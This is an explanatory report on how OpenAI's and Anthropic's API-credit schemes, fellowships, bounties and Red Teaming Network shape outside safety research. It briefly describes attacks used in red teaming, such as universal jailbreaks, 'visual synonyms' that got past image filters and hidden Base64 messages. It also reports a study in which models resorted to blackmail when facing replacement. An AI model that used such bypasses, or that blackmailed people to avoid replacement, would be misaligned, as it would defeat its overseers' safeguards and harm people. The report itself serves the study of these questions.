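# How AI companies' access programmes and fellowships shape outside safety research

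## What the programmes are and how they could steer research

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can fail or do harm, and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which only a handful of companies build. Two of these companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), also run programmes that can give outside safety researchers access to a model, money, computing power or a supervisor. The companies favour certain topics, choose among applicants and set conditions of use, so the programmes may affect which problems outside researchers study.

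The simplest kind of scheme gives away API credits. An API, or application programming interface, lets a researcher's own software send a model thousands of prompts and record the replies. The company normally charges by the amount of text, and credits are prepaid use. Companies also pay outside experts for red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully to find its flaws. They make grants to university laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. They run fellowships, which are fixed-term paid research places with a mentor, for people who do not become employees. They also sometimes invite selected researchers to test a model that is not yet public.

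### Why outsiders apply

The leading models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the model on its own servers and customers can reach it only through a chat window or an API. Universities rarely build comparable models. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, report that 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry. They also report that in 2021 the United States government put $1.5 billion into non-defence academic research on AI, while Google spent about as much on its AI laboratory, DeepMind.

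*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of outside access to closed models. With black-box access, a researcher can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, for example the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access opens the whole system, including its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular input), and lets the researcher fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). Outsiders mostly get black-box access, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even that is at the developer's discretion.

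Anyone who can buy API use already has black-box access to a public model, so credits mainly lower the price. The price matters because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a careful experiment repeats each prompt many times. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 AI researchers, including a doctoral student who said that without credits such experiments "can get pretty expensive". Researchers can instead download an open model and run it themselves, but then they need the hardware, and the model may be too weak to show the behaviour they want to study. Another interviewee wanted to know how models keep track of what x and y stand for. GPT-4 did this easily, but the downloadable models of the time struggled, and the researcher wondered whether it was worth studying the mechanism of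 something the model could not do. Those models are long obsolete, but the same problem returns whenever a new ability appears first in a closed model.

The evidence that mentors are scarce is more indirect. When Anthropic announced its fellowship, it wrote that many talented researchers and engineers wanted to work on AI safety but did not know how to move into the field. A company launching a mentoring scheme would naturally see a need for one. Still, the field is young and has few experienced people, many of whom work at the companies.

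### Topics that recur

Four technical topics come up repeatedly in these programmes. All four belong wholly or partly to alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

Interpretability researchers examine what happens inside a model to try to work out how it arrives at its outputs. One hope is to build a kind of lie detector for AI.

Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people check other AI systems' work when it is too complex for people to check alone. A typical example is a program with a million lines of code.

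Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving safely when someone designs inputs to make it misbehave. Users call a successful input a jailbreak.

Model organisms are models, or staged situations, in which researchers produce a suspected kind of misbehaviour so they can study it under controlled conditions. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose.

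### Five channels

A research agenda is the set of problems a researcher or field chooses to work on and the methods accepted for studying them. A company's programme can influence an agenda through the people it admits, the topics it lists, what its access technically permits, what participants may publish, and the jobs participants get afterwards.

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits free credits to nonprofits and to researchers with an active affiliation to a university or other research organisation. A capable person working alone between jobs cannot apply, however good their idea is. If people outside institutions tend to notice different problems from people inside them, this rule affects which topics get studied, even though it doesn't mention topics.

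The programmes steer research most visibly through their lists of topics. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) reserves free credits for safety and alignment topics "that we consider high priority", and researchers in other fields must pay. A researcher with two unfunded project ideas therefore has a reason to start with the one on the list. Broader lists steer research less. OpenAI's areas of interest for its credits include fairness and the effects of AI on society, and it also invites proposals on questions it has not thought of.

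Technical limits can rule out a project. One academic told Bucknall and Trager that there was no project without a practical way to fine-tune a model, because the whole question was how fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour. Interpretability research is affected most, because it often requires researchers to inspect and alter a model's internals. None of the 25 interpretability papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample relied on an API alone. Yet OpenAI names interpretability as an area of interest for credits that buy API use, the form of access least suited to it.

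Restrictions on publication steer research more slowly. In 2023, OpenAI told applicants to its paid red-teaming network that they would work under a non-disclosure agreement. It added that it had published many red-teaming findings itself, in blog posts and in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. So a discovery may well reach the public, but the tester cannot count on turning it into a paper. An academic who needs papers to get their next job might reasonably spend the time on other work.

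Jobs are the last way the programmes could steer research, and perhaps the most far-reaching. Anthropic says that over 35 per cent of its past fellows joined the company full-time. A student who hears that figure may start working on the problems the company favours a year or two before applying, and may continue after being rejected. But one would also expect a figure like this if Anthropic picked fellows who already shared its interests and then hired the best of them.

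### Selection and steering

A programme has a selection effect when it picks people who already meant to study its topics, and a steering effect when it causes people to study topics they would not otherwise have chosen. The two can look identical from outside, and this ambiguity affects the whole subject.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people apply to a fellowship and that 40 of them already plan to work on interpretability. The company admits 20 people, 16 of them from those 40. Interpretability then makes up 80 per cent of the cohort, against 40 per cent of the applicants. The difference comes entirely from selection, since nobody changed topic, but an observer might conclude that the company had turned young researchers towards its favourite subject.

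In a second version of this invented example, three of the other four fellows drop their own plans after meeting their mentors and take up interpretability, bringing the cohort to 95 per cent interpretability. Only the last 15 percentage points are due to steering, and readers could not tell from the finished papers which fellows had changed their plans. To find out, someone would need a record of what each applicant planned before seeing the company's list, and would also need to know what the rejected applicants did next, since they show what happens without the programme. Plans written on the application form are a poor substitute, because applicants write them to please the company. The figures that companies do publish measure other things. Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, which is a good sign of productivity but does not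 show what they would have worked on otherwise.

Selection is not harmless, though, because it can shift a field's agenda even when no individual changes topic, as in the first version of the example. Suppose that each of the 100 applicants there would have written one paper without help, 40 of them on interpretability, and that a fellowship enables each of the 20 fellows to write one more. The group now produces 120 papers, of which 56 concern interpretability, so the topic's share rises from 40 to about 47 per cent.

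The clearest direct testimony of researchers changing topic is about lack of access. Seven of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed, all of them academics, said that whether a project went ahead could depend on having a suitable model. One recalled that the laboratory "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". This is good evidence that access changes what people study, but it does not show how a company programme affects their choices. Free access might let a researcher return to the original idea, or it might equally draw them towards a third one that the company prefers.

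### The companies' reasons

Companies have ordinary reasons for limiting what they give, including security and staff time. Researchers who study the filters that block dangerous requests learn how to get around them, and attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues point out that even grey-box access lets outsiders infer details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities. Anthropic says it sometimes receives thousands of applications for credits in a single week, and gives this as its reason for not replying individually to people it turns down. Charnock and colleagues think companies could handle both problems with measures familiar from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and a single staff member who deals with the evaluators. They may be right, but they concede that some of the more ambitious technical tools are still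 too slow and cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

Some of the reasons for giving amount to an open intention to steer research. In December 2023 OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, for work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI believed that such systems could arrive within ten years and that existing methods might fail on them. It required no previous experience in alignment and said that it particularly wanted to bring new people into the field. Someone who holds those beliefs will think it a success if a good physicist leaves another problem to work on this one. Whether this steering is bad depends on whether the company is right about which problems are urgent, and on what the physicist would have done instead.

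The safety programmes name preferred problems, even where they leave room for others. OpenAI took a different approach in July 2026, when it offered 100,000 academics a year of free ChatGPT use for research in general. It said its strategy was "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention", in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026).

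### The critics' worry

Critics worry that the researchers who ought to examine these companies depend on them for models, money and careers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It uses the term "industrial selection" for a company finding scientists whose outlook already suits it, funding them and then leaving them alone. Without anyone having to distort a result, the funded scientists publish more, rise further and eventually edit the journals. Something like this happened in heart medicine, where drug companies supported researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. Selection in the fellowship example works in the same way, with fellowships also influencing researchers' careers.

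Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe a collaboration in which Meta gave academics rare access to its data but required its approval for every experimental design. The outside observer overseeing the project called this "independence by permission". Companies can also influence researchers less openly, because some fear losing access if they publish something unwelcome. AI companies do keep the power to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), for researchers testing unreleased models, allowed the company to do so without notice.

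Most of this evidence comes from social media, and the analogy with AI safety is imperfect. Only Meta has the records of what its users saw, whereas safety researchers can often fall back on a downloadable model. AI companies also pay for some research that reflects badly on them. Fellows at Anthropic tested 16 leading models in simulated offices and found that models from several companies resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. A company intent on hiding the dangers of AI would probably not have funded that work. Chesterman and Loy, however, think that other harms receive less attention, and they name bias in systems already in use as a subject that corporate research is less likely to support. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to separate companies and universities completely, because that would make some research impossible.

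### New people and established methods

Several programmes deliberately admit people with unusual backgrounds. OpenAI sought anthropologists, lawyers, linguists and child safety specialists for its red-teaming network, and did not require experience with AI. Its Safety Fellowship welcomes applications from social scientists as well as computer scientists (OpenAI, 2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI says it is especially interested in work that is "empirically grounded, technically strong", and it expects fellows to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test that gives each model a score).

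It is reasonable to ask newcomers to use established methods, because other people can repeat the work and compare the results, and mentors can supervise only what they understand. However, the choice of method also largely determines which question gets studied. A sociologist might join such a programme hoping to interview teachers about how pupils rely on chatbots. Interviews are empirical, and OpenAI's wording does not exclude them. But with five months, a mentor trained in machine learning and peers who are building benchmarks, the sociologist may instead produce a benchmark of chatbot answers to homework questions. That could be useful, but it would measure the chatbot's replies rather than what happens in the classroom. The programme would then have admitted a new kind of researcher without giving that person framework authority, which is the power to decide what counts as harm, which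 measures to use and how to analyse the results.

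## Free API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each give approved safety researchers API credits, normally worth up to $1,000. OpenAI's scheme is older. When OpenAI launched its API in June 2020, it mentioned an "academic access program" through which a very small number of outside researchers were studying misuse. On an early form for the scheme that followed, *Researcher Access Program Application*, OpenAI asked applicants how much money they needed, stated no limit and warned that only successful applicants would hear back. Researchers can now ask for up to $1,000, and OpenAI emails each applicant after reviewing the application.

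OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* encourages early-stage researchers to apply, especially those with little money or institutional support. The credits work with any of OpenAI's publicly available models and expire after 12 months. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, then takes four to six weeks to deliver the credits. Someone who applies just after the March review may therefore wait until July or August. That delay is manageable for a doctoral project but could be too long for a master's thesis or a quick test of a newly released model.

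OpenAI also ties each award to the institution on the application, so researchers who change university cannot take unused credits with them and must apply again. This rule most affects people early in their careers, who move most often and are the group OpenAI most wants to help. Reviewers check that the applicant and institution are genuine and ask whether the proposal fits the programme's "objectives and research priorities". OpenAI does not mention the quality of the experimental design, so on paper a lot depends on the topic.

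### OpenAI's two lists of topics

OpenAI publishes two different lists of the areas it wants to support. Both include alignment, fairness, effects on society and misuse. The list on the application portal also includes interpretability, robustness and interdisciplinary research (work that draws on fields such as philosophy and cognitive science). The list on the page that introduces the application omits these three and instead includes human-AI interaction, economic impacts, generalisation (how well a model copes with unfamiliar tasks) and work with images, audio and video.

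The dates don't support the conclusion that OpenAI dropped interpretability and robustness. The portal, which carries a notice of 3 February 2025 that applications had reopened, still showed its seven areas in August 2026. The other list, with eight areas, was in circulation by 16 February 2025, when The Arts Incubator, an arts collective in Winnipeg, reproduced it in full in *Apply for the OpenAI Researcher Access Program*. OpenAI still had that list on its site in June 2026. Both lists have apparently been online for well over a year, and careless upkeep may explain the difference better than a change of policy.

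The portal's list is a revision of a third, older list in OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, which still describes GPT-3, a model from 2020, as the company's large language model. The two lists name the same areas, often in the same words, except that OpenAI replaced "model exploration" with effects on society. Model exploration meant open-ended study of what models could and couldn't do, including their grasp of common sense.

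The differences could still affect applicants. A robustness researcher who reads only the eight-area list might reasonably decide not to apply. That page also lacks the portal's invitation to propose other questions. On alignment, OpenAI first asks on the portal what objective, "if any", a model is pursuing. On the eight-area page it asks only how to bring AI's objectives closer to human preferences, which assumes that the AI has objectives. A researcher who doubts that would find more encouragement on the portal.

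OpenAI has sometimes interpreted its topics broadly. The Arts Incubator won a place in May 2024 and used AI for purposes including digital storytelling, youth programmes and grant writing. This suggests that an applicant did not need to be working on technical safety, though it is one award from before the scheme reopened. OpenAI now says that nonprofits may use credits for research but not for operational support.

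### Anthropic's unnamed priorities

OpenAI gives applicants a list of topics to fit their proposals to, but Anthropic doesn't name the "high priority" safety topics that qualify for credits in its description of its scheme. Its applicants have to guess, and the obvious place to look is the company's published research. This could draw proposals closer to Anthropic's agenda than a published list would, although nobody seems to have studied how applicants respond.

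Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and normally gives $1,000 in credits, with more in rare cases. It reserves the right to reject an application for any reason. It notifies successful applicants promptly but doesn't reply to the rest. Rejected researchers are invited to apply again after significant time has passed, but newcomers have little idea what to change because they can't tell whether the topic was wrong, the plan was weak or there were too many applications.

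Before a revision in July 2024, Anthropic asked alignment researchers to apply for credits by email and promised a response within a few business days. It asked for their institution, role, professional profiles, links to their most relevant alignment research, and two or three sentences about their plan. Most of this concerned the applicant's record, which would have helped people who already worked in alignment. The current form asks about the team and the research topic.

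Anthropic is much more generous to researchers who use its models for science. Its separate AI for Science Program, which Anthropic still described as open in March 2026, also gives free credits and concentrates on biology. The University of British Columbia's notice to staff, *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025), lists awards of up to $20,000, while The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reports $20,000 a month. Even the lower figure is twenty times the usual safety award. This gives a computational biologist who could do either a financial reason to use Claude to study proteins rather than study how Claude goes wrong.

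OpenAI also treats economists separately. The application for its Economic Research Exchange asks whether a project needs approved data on how people use ChatGPT or other products. Researchers cannot buy this data with API credits.

### What the credits cannot buy

Anthropic's credits cover its standard public models. They don't give access to unreleased models, which the company reserves for a few testing partners, or to all the models it has announced. According to TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'*, researchers who want the expanded capabilities of Mythos 5.2, announced in November 2026, must apply through verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. The credits are therefore best suited to studying the models that ordinary customers use.

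Anthropic lets people request certain retired models, but through a separate form and at the standard price. A researcher may therefore have to pay to repeat a published experiment on the original model, even though a new experiment on a current model can be free.

Anthropic's scheme does not include fine-tuning. OpenAI used to offer it to any API customer but is now closing the service. Since 7 May 2026 it has refused fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, which already shuts out new credit holders. Even active customers will lose the option on 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of features due for withdrawal. Yet the portal still lists questions about how researchers might align a model's objective through fine-tuning and whether they can train models to meet safety requirements very reliably. Anyone who took up either question now would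 need an open model or special permission.

Without fine-tuning, researchers can't build a model organism by training a model to misbehave, but they can still write prompts that give a model an incentive to misbehave. These experiments may answer a different question, since a model that misbehaves under pressure need not resemble one that learned to misbehave in training. Credits are even less useful for interpretability research, so leaving it off OpenAI's eight-area list may do little harm.

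### Misuse research under the ordinary rules

Recipients of Anthropic's credits get no exemption from its usage policy, and the company's enforcement team steps in when an organisation breaks the policy too often. This affects red teaming most, because testing whether Claude refuses dangerous requests involves sending it dangerous requests. Anthropic advises research programmes to share a single account and judges violations across the whole organisation, so one person's jailbreak tests could put everyone's access at risk.

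A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can get around this. The employee can start an internal approval process, and if it succeeds, Anthropic labels the account accordingly. A sensible reason for this rule is that the employee can vouch for the experiment, whereas a stranger's experiment may look exactly like an attack. But the rule closes a whole kind of research to people without a contact at the company, which invites the charge of favouritism. It also favours questions that interest an employee enough to collaborate on them.

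Anthropic directs jailbreak specialists to its bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws. In *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company says it wants universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get forbidden answers to any request. The jailbreaks must also defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, automatic filters on the model's inputs and outputs. For the bounty Anthropic announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), researchers had to apply for an invitation because the company wanted to keep its feedback timely.

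The bounty suits someone who wants to find and report a vulnerability, but it is a poor fit for many scientific questions. For example, a linguist may want to know whether fifty ordinary jailbreaks succeed more often in Hindi than in English. Each jailbreak might be too narrow to earn a reward, and the bounty doesn't pay for the comparison, which would be the interesting result. If the linguist used free credits instead, the prompts might trigger Anthropic's enforcement.

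Recipients of OpenAI's credits must also follow its usage policies, and they can appeal a warning or suspension they think was a mistake. Yet OpenAI lists misuse and red-teaming methods among its areas of interest, so it encourages the work most likely to trigger a warning. Its *Safety Bug Bounty* does not cover jailbreaks, but the company occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks, which researchers can apply to join.

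The rules on publishing are looser. OpenAI says it welcomes papers about its API and doesn't ask to approve them. It asks authors to report safety and security problems immediately, and warns that it may act to protect users when a paper concerns misuse. These terms are much easier for a university researcher to accept than a non-disclosure agreement.

### What $1,000 buys

Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about four characters long. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at $4 per million input tokens (the text a researcher sends) and $20 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). These prices had not changed by mid-November.

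A short exchange with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.018 ($0.008 for input and $0.010 for output), so $1,000 buys about 55,000 exchanges. A researcher could ask the model 500 questions, each in ten different wordings, and repeat each version ten times. Those 50,000 calls would cost $900. A cheap model can grade the answers. If grading each answer used the same number of tokens, Claude Haiku 5.5 would grade all of them for about $23.

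This is a serious experiment that could measure how much a model's answers depend on phrasing, or how often it refuses harmless requests. If an odd behaviour turned up once in 10,000 calls, the researcher could expect to see it about five times. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait in a queue, so the same credits would pay for twice as many calls.

Agents cost far more. An agent is a model that works through a long task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Its software usually sends the record of earlier steps back to the model each time, so the input grows with every step. A run with 1 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $5 ($4 for input and $1 for output), so the grant covers 200 runs. The researcher could do 100 runs in which the agent believes someone is watching it and 100 in which it doesn't. This experiment would very probably detect a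 rise in the rate of misbehaviour from 10 per cent in one condition to 30 per cent in the other, but would usually miss a rise from 10 to 15 per cent. If an agent did something dangerous in 1 per cent of runs, the researcher would have a 13 per cent chance of not seeing it in any of the 200.

These numbers vary greatly by model. The figures below are rounded down and assume that no prompt to Haiku exceeds 100,000 tokens, above which its price goes up.

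| Claude model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Short exchanges for $1,000 | Agent runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 2.2 million | 8,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 111,000 | 400 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 55,000 | 200 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 27,000 | 100 |

A skilled programmer can get more runs from the grant by keeping repeated text in a temporary store called a cache. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens when Opus 5.5 rereads text from it. Suppose 900,000 of the million input tokens in an agent run repeat earlier text. Rereading them costs $0.18, storing the other 100,000 costs $0.50, and the output still costs $1. The run now costs $1.68, and the grant pays for nearly 600 runs. A sociologist without an engineer to help might never discover caching and would get a third as many runs from the same grant.

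Prices have also fallen. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, cost $15 and $75 per million tokens, so the same agent run would have cost $18.75 and the grant would have covered 53 runs. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because Anthropic says its recent models split the same text into about 30 per cent more tokens. After adjusting for that, $1,000 of credits still buys nearly three times as much as it did then.

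So the grant can pay for a thorough study of short answers, but often only for a pilot study of agents. A test of 100 agent tasks with five attempts at each would cost $2,500 on Opus 5.5 without caching. The credits also work only on the granting company's models. Anyone who wants to compare Claude with OpenAI's models needs two awards or other funding, and a researcher with a single award has a reason to study only that company's products.

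### How much a small grant steers

Nobody has to use these schemes, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they steer research much. Both companies sell API access to the public, and Anthropic tells applicants that they can buy credits while they wait. A well-funded laboratory is unlikely to change its plans for $1,000. It may apply for credits to support a project it has already chosen, and carry on if it is turned down.

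The list of topics matters much more to a student with no research budget, because an experiment that costs $1,000 in total may not happen without the award. OpenAI says it especially wants to help such people. Any steering effect is therefore likely to be small on average and strongest among those with the fewest alternatives. Credits may also influence researchers' methods more than their topics, since they pay only for sending prompts to a finished model.

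Nobody outside the companies can currently measure these effects, because neither company publishes how many awards it has made or which papers resulted. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public pages of ten access programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026 and found no count of awards and no measure of use or results for either credit scheme. She relied on an AI model to classify the pages, but two separate passes agreed on these findings.

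Counting awards would not answer the question either, because some awards go unused. Lavinda won a free 25-seat workspace through a different scheme. Her university's policy required her to ask whether her students could use it, and 18 days after asking she had no substantive answer.

Acknowledgements in papers are another way to trace the credits, but their wording varies. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) thanks "OpenAI Research Credits" by name. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) thanks OpenAI for "research access to several LLMs", which may or may not refer to this scheme. Both papers also had several larger backers. The first had support from Microsoft, a foundation and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and the second from Microsoft and Spanish and European public funds. The $1,000 from OpenAI is therefore unlikely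 to have determined either paper's topic.

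## OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

When OpenAI pays outside experts for red teaming, it decides which model they test and, in large part, what they look for, whereas researchers with API credits choose their own experiments. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) dates the practice to the 2022 launch of DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI brought in experts again before it released the language model GPT-4 in 2023. That September, it announced the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts it could call on throughout a model's development, to replace what it called "one-off engagements".

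### An open call that closed

OpenAI listed 26 domains of interest, including chemistry, finance, anthropology and child safety. Applicants needed expertise in a relevant domain, a passion for improving AI safety and no conflicts of interest. They did not need technical ability. OpenAI also looked for people from under-represented groups, a wide geographical spread and fluency in more than one language. It promised to pay members for their time on projects but published no rate, and it said that even five hours a year would be valuable.

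Joining did not guarantee work. OpenAI chooses members for each project and said it would emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns. That is a sensible way to get variety, but someone who learned a lot in one campaign may not be asked back.

Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI wrote at the time that it might reopen them "in the near future", but in November 2026 its announcement still showed the 2023 closing date. The network was still in use in December 2024, when OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* named it as part of the company's existing testing process. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also described it in the present tense in April 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a long account of its outside testing published that November, mentioned "structured red teaming efforts" but did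 not name the network. OpenAI may still be calling on the people it chose in 2023, but it appears not to have reopened applications.

OpenAI's newer openings call for a narrower range of expertise. For the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI invited "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and considered new applicants. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that the company also planned to hire red-teaming organisations as part of its work on cyberattacks. An anthropologist could have joined the network in 2023 but would have little reason to apply for either of these.

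### Who sets the questions

Ahmad and colleagues divide a campaign into four steps. OpenAI selects testers to suit the domains it has prioritised, chooses which version of the model they will use, gives them software and instructions, and turns their results into evaluations, which are tests it can repeat on later models. Its staff generally set the initial priorities because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model should be able to do, whereas outsiders would struggle to anticipate the risks of features they don't know about.

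Because OpenAI's staff choose the domains before recruiting testers, they may recruit nobody from a domain they overlook, and then nobody in the campaign is well placed to point out the gap. For GPT-4, the company prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model could act autonomously or seek power. For DALL·E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias.

Testers have some room to propose other risks. Ahmad and colleagues write that outsiders help to "further specify or broaden" the areas of testing. In exploratory campaigns OpenAI often lets them test the model as they choose, while in structured campaigns it may fix the domains, the kinds of attacker to imagine and the format of the report. A chat window also encourages more exploration than a data-labelling screen, which directs testers to specific tasks.

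Testers typically record each prompt and reply, the type of problem, a risk rating and their reasons for it. OpenAI's staff then check whether the example breaks an existing policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Outside testers can therefore identify a harm and argue that it is serious, but OpenAI decides whether to treat it as one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and companies may disagree about acceptable behaviour, and they call for "externally specified thresholds" to accompany red teaming.

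### The GPT-4o campaign

The best-documented campaign tested GPT-4o, a model that can listen to speech and answer aloud. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside testers with backgrounds in 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them and worked from early March to late June 2024. The card doesn't explain how OpenAI recruited them, but it lists their fields of expertise as the same 26 domains, in the same order, as the network's call. Many of the testers therefore probably came from the network.

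In the first phase, ten people tested an unfinished version of the model in single-exchange conversations. In the second, 30 tested a version that had early safeguards and also accepted images. In the third, 65 tested improved safeguards in longer conversations, and in the fourth, 65 compared near-final versions in the iPhone app. OpenAI gave the testers a brief broad enough to allow unexpected findings, asking them to explore what the model could do, assess new risks and try to defeat the safeguards.

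The model occasionally and unexpectedly imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, it bursts out "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's. In response, OpenAI trained the model to use approved voices and added a classifier, a separate program that stops the output when it detects any other voice. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voices.

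Because the testers spoke a range of languages, their recordings also showed that the classifier performed unevenly across languages, which an English-speaking group could easily have missed. OpenAI admitted that it still cut off some non-English conversations unnecessarily. Ahmad and colleagues add that the testers' varied voices and accents helped the company build evaluations of how well GPT-4o served different speakers.

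Other findings had less effect. Testers got the model to repeat conspiracy theories aloud, and they worried that falsehoods might be more persuasive in speech, especially emotional speech. OpenAI listed this among the problems whose safeguards were still at an early stage, and cited its own survey of over 3,800 people, in which audio clips voiced by the AI shifted political opinions 78 per cent as much as clips recorded by humans. OpenAI had chosen to compare AI voices with human ones, but the testers had asked whether a falsehood is more dangerous when people hear it than when they read it. OpenAI also tested written text, but on different political questions, so its results do not settle the matter.

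The public cannot tell what else the testers reported. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had "the final say" on which material from outside evaluators goes into system cards, and that it shows evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it.

### How a discovery becomes a test

OpenAI's work on DALL·E 3 illustrates the last step of a campaign. Testers exploring freely found that the system could produce misleading images and pictures of self-harm, and that certain jailbreaks got it to produce sexual content. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like theirs on some of these subjects. It then used another GPT-4 program to check whether the language model that passes requests to DALL·E 3 had refused each prompt or rewritten it acceptably. The company could repeat this test on later versions with little effort and without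 the testers.

Some of the testers' discoveries lead directly to new safeguards. DALL·E testers found they could get around the ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before releasing the system. In a talk summarised in OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assessments, said that findings often lead to new policies, lists of blocked words or changes to the model.

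GPT-4's outside testers noticed that it could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64, which makes ordinary writing look like gibberish. This prompted OpenAI to study whether one model could disguise a message for another to read. By September 2023 the company had published tests of this ability, and steganography, the practice of hiding messages, was one of the network's 26 domains. This is good evidence that outside testers can add a topic to a company's research agenda. But the testers made the discovery before the network existed, so it supports outside testing in general more than a standing pool of testers.

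### Whose agenda the network broadens

The network probably broadened what OpenAI itself examined, although the company might have found some of the same problems without help. The effect on academic research is likely much smaller. If 100 members each worked ten hours in a year, OpenAI would receive 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's full-time work. It could draw on a wide range of expertise, but no member would have time for a proper study. In ten hours, a sociologist could spot a stereotype in a chatbot's replies but couldn't find out how the chatbot affects a community.

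Confidentiality also makes the work harder to build on. Members can publish their own research, but OpenAI warned them that project work might stay confidential indefinitely. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with third-party assessors, such as the evaluation organisations that test models before release. Under those terms, assessors may publish for academic purposes if OpenAI approves the text in writing, and the outputs of unreleased model versions are confidential. OpenAI does not say whether network members sign similar terms.

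Suppose a linguist in the network has to keep findings confidential and discovers that an early version of a model produces poor Hausa. The linguist could wait for the release and repeat the test on the public model. If OpenAI had fixed the fault by then, though, there would be little left to publish. Hausa speakers would benefit, while other linguists might never learn how to look for the same fault elsewhere. An outsider who tests a released model independently has less to keep confidential but starts later.

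A few paid hours are unlikely to change a career, so any influence on members' research is probably weak. Early access to models could make it stronger. Ahmad and colleagues warn about "picking early winners", because testers often have research interests of their own and see new models before their rivals do. A physicist who finds during testing that a model can discuss research-level quantum mechanics may begin planning experiments with it. Outsiders could not easily trace that change of direction to OpenAI, because the physicist would have to keep the details of the testing secret.

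OpenAI also now uses the term red teaming more narrowly. In 2023 it noted that the term covered a broad range of methods, including open-ended exploration of what a model can do. In November 2025 it described red teaming as stress-testing particular safeguards, and distinguished this from "subject-matter expert probing". In an example it gave of probing, specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that never refuses requests. They then answered a question chosen by OpenAI, scoring how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. The company consults other professions through separate groups, including a network of physicians and a council on well-being, so some of the original variety may have moved there.

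Automation could narrow the work further. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) calls current approaches to red teaming "not scalable" and introduces a model trained to attack other models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), the model sends a prompt, reads the reply and keeps refining the attacks that work. This allows far more attempts than people could make, but an automated attacker needs a definition of success. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes an earlier method that rewarded the attacking model for getting a specific kind of forbidden advice and for varying its attacks. A system trained that way should be good at finding new routes to a known harm, but it would have earned no reward for noticing that GPT-4o copied people's voices unless someone had already decided that this was a harm.

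### What red teamers report

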